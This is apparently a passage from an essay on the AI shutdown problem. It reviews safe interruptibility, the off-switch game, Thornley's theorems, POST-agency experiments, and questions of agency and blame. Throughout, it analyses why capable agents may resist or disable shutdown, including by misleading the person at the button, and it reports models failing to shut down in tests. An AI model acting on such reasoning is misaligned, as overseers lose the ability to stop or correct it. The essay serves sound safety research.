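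Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it estimates an action's value, which includes the reward it expects afterwards. Q-learning, a common method, calculates this value as if the robot will next take the best action available, so a forced shutdown does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, another method, uses the action that actually came next, even if a person forced it, so each shutdown makes going outside look worse. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the long run and that Sarsa is not, though Sarsa becomes so if it replaces the forced action in its estimate with one the robot would have chosen itself.

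The proof requires that the button sometimes fail at random early in training, because a robot that people always stopped in the same place might never learn what to do there. The approach also produces a robot that does not prepare for interruptions, even predictable ones. Owners who shut it down at two every morning would want it to put down whatever it was carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong say that this problem may need a completely different solution.

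### The off-switch game

An agent that can plan around its off switch needs a reason not to disable it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that the agent's uncertainty about what people want can provide that reason. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

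Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human can always tell a good plan from a bad one, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because she allows the good plans and stops the bad ones. The robot serves her better by waiting because her decision carries information about whether the plan is good. A switch that only lightning could trip would give the robot no such reason to wait, since lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

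People make mistakes, however. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the good plans contribute 6(1 − e) and the bad ones −4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. This beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the plan is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours its plan has reason to wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. Larger losses strengthen the case for waiting, as the table shows for plans that would gain 10 if good.

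| Chance the plan is good | Loss if it is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 95% | 100 | 4.5 | 9.5 | about 34% |

A fixed error rate simplifies the arithmetic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less often when more is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

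Human control is therefore not always the better option in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it was taking to preschool. A program in a benefits office that followed this reasoning would have less reason to wait for a caseworker with 72 seconds per file than for one with 12 minutes. Overwork would weaken the caseworker's veto in two ways, since she would catch fewer errors and the program would have less reason to wait for her decision.

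Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. A robot that had another way to find out what the human wanted might also disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports, citing *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), that even an agent that shares the human's aims may resist shutdown if it has private information. For example, a program that has read a letter the caseworker cannot open may serve her aims better by acting without her than by letting her decide without the letter.

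### Why useful agents have reasons to interfere

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that these demands conflict. The theorems are about agents' preferences, but an agent only has to act as if it had preferences for them to apply, so they don't assume that it has feelings or a survival instinct.

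The first theorem is that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the pressing of the button, and an agent that prefers to be off will try to cause it. The second theorem shows that an agent will rarely have no preference either way. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and it prefers more facts when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes as better, worse or exactly equal, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. For example, if five facts in a short life tie with three in a long one, then the agent prefers four in a long life to five in a short one, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

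The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it discovering 101 tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more facts it will give up. This is awkward for designers, since an agent with no patience is of little use.

Thornley doubts that training agents not to interfere with the shutdown button would provide enough assurance. An agent can interfere in many ways, including by misleading the person who would press the button, and nobody can yet tell whether it has learned a general aversion to interfering or only to avoid particular methods. An aversion that held during training might also fail when the agent had much more to gain by interfering. In tests, including those in *ShutdownMod* (2026), some AI models have failed to shut down on request.

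*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that Thornley's theorems show less than they seem to. When Thorstad's dog picks something up on a walk, he would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet told to stop. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that gives any weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad says that predicting a catastrophe requires assuming that agents care very little about what people want, which is a much stronger claim than that they sometimes disobey. This is a fair point about what the theorems prove. But an agent that obeys when it has little to lose by stopping may not obey when it has a lot to lose, and Thornley's doubt about the strength of trained aversions concerns the latter case.

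### Proposed answers

Most proposals change what the agent believes or prefers. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several besides the off-switch game and safe interruptibility. Designers could make the agent believe that shutdown is impossible, or adjust its goals so that it always values shutting down exactly as much as carrying on. They could also make shutdown its goal and useful work the way to reach it, or give it goals that expire after a set time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks safety strictly above the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it.

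In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley drops the assumption that the agent can rank any two outcomes, which people often cannot do. Someone who always picks mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint may still choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. Thornley would train agents to lack a preference between lives of different lengths in the same way. The fact-finding agent would still prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, but no number of extra facts would make it prefer a long life to a short one. It would then have no reason to give up facts for a longer life.

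Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way on small grids containing coins to collect and a button that delayed shutdown. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing each length half the time. They were also 11 to 18 per cent better than ordinary agents at collecting the coins available in the length they chose. A language model that picked from written options scored 0.96 for neutrality.

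Thorstad objects that this measure overstates how useful the agents are. A perfectly neutral agent would choose a longer game only half the time, even if it offered a hundred times as many coins. This is a real drawback, but people want to decide for themselves whether to keep a machine running, and they can still leave it on when they think the extra time is worth having.

### Being overruled

Even if agency requires custody, a person's power to veto what a machine does does not seem to prevent the machine from being an agent. If it did, most employees would not be agents at work either. Suppose a caseworker weighs the evidence and decides to grant a claim. If her supervisor could overrule her but lets the decision stand, the caseworker is still the one who decided and who granted the claim.

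hn.cbp's account does not imply otherwise, since it requires only that the caseworker can stop the decision, whether or not other people can stop it too. She holds a veto over her own act if she can withdraw her approval before it takes effect. She has the last word if nobody else can change the result. A supervisor who can only block approvals takes away her last word on granting the claim but leaves her veto intact, because the claim still fails if she withdraws. If the supervisor can reverse her refusals as well, she can no longer make sure of either result and has lost custody of the decision. Black, who would have forced Jones to act, had this more intrusive kind of power.

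The robot in the off-switch game resembles the caseworker whose supervisor can only block approvals. By waiting, it lets the human make the final decision on whether it goes ahead, but it was free to switch itself off instead. Under Thornley's stricter definition, the agent must also not try to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement because people may want an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

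On recent accounts of agency in AI, a machine can be an agent even if a human can veto its decisions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees, such as pursuing goals, planning and learning from mistakes. One of the seven is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the others without outside control or intervention. On this view, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to be an agent, and giving its owner an off switch reduces only its autonomy, if anything.

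MacDermott, Fox and colleagues look instead for options, influence and adaptation, meaning that an agent can do different things, that what it does has consequences, and that it behaves differently when those consequences change. They note that a man whose sprinkler has broken has no agency over watering the lawn. By this standard, using a veto constantly reduces the agency of whoever is subject to it more than merely having one does. A caseworker whose supervisor overrules everything has almost no influence on who gets paid, and she may stop adapting her decisions to the claims because nothing depends on what she decides.

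### Who answers for the machine's acts

If the caseworker grants a claim she should have refused and her supervisor carelessly lets it through, both may be to blame, and the supervisor's carelessness does not excuse the caseworker. If a program replaces the caseworker, blame may no longer be shared in this way, because a program may have agency in Chai and Railton's sense without being a fitting target of blame. Shifting the blame a human caseworker would have borne onto the supervisor would make her a moral crumple zone, since she is still to blame only for her own failure to use an effective veto.

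The people who set the program's goals have a closer connection to what it does. According to Chai and Railton, people still specify most AI systems' goals and leave the systems to work out the steps, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination. Both the passenger and the car's designers contribute to the result, but if the car runs a red light, the passenger could hardly have foreseen it, whereas the designers should have tested for it.

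Interrupting a machine can also make a person answerable for what it does next. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption replaces the robot's own choices with behaviour that someone else chose, such as stepping away from a cliff. If the robot steps back onto a bystander's foot, the question is whether the person who interrupted it should have looked first or an engineer should have chosen a safer response.

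If the supervisor presses the button in time and the machine finds a way around it, she has the same excuse as if the button had been broken. The designers do not have that excuse. Published theorems and test results suggest that a capable agent may interfere with its own off switch, so designers who sell such an agent without checking for this can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it.
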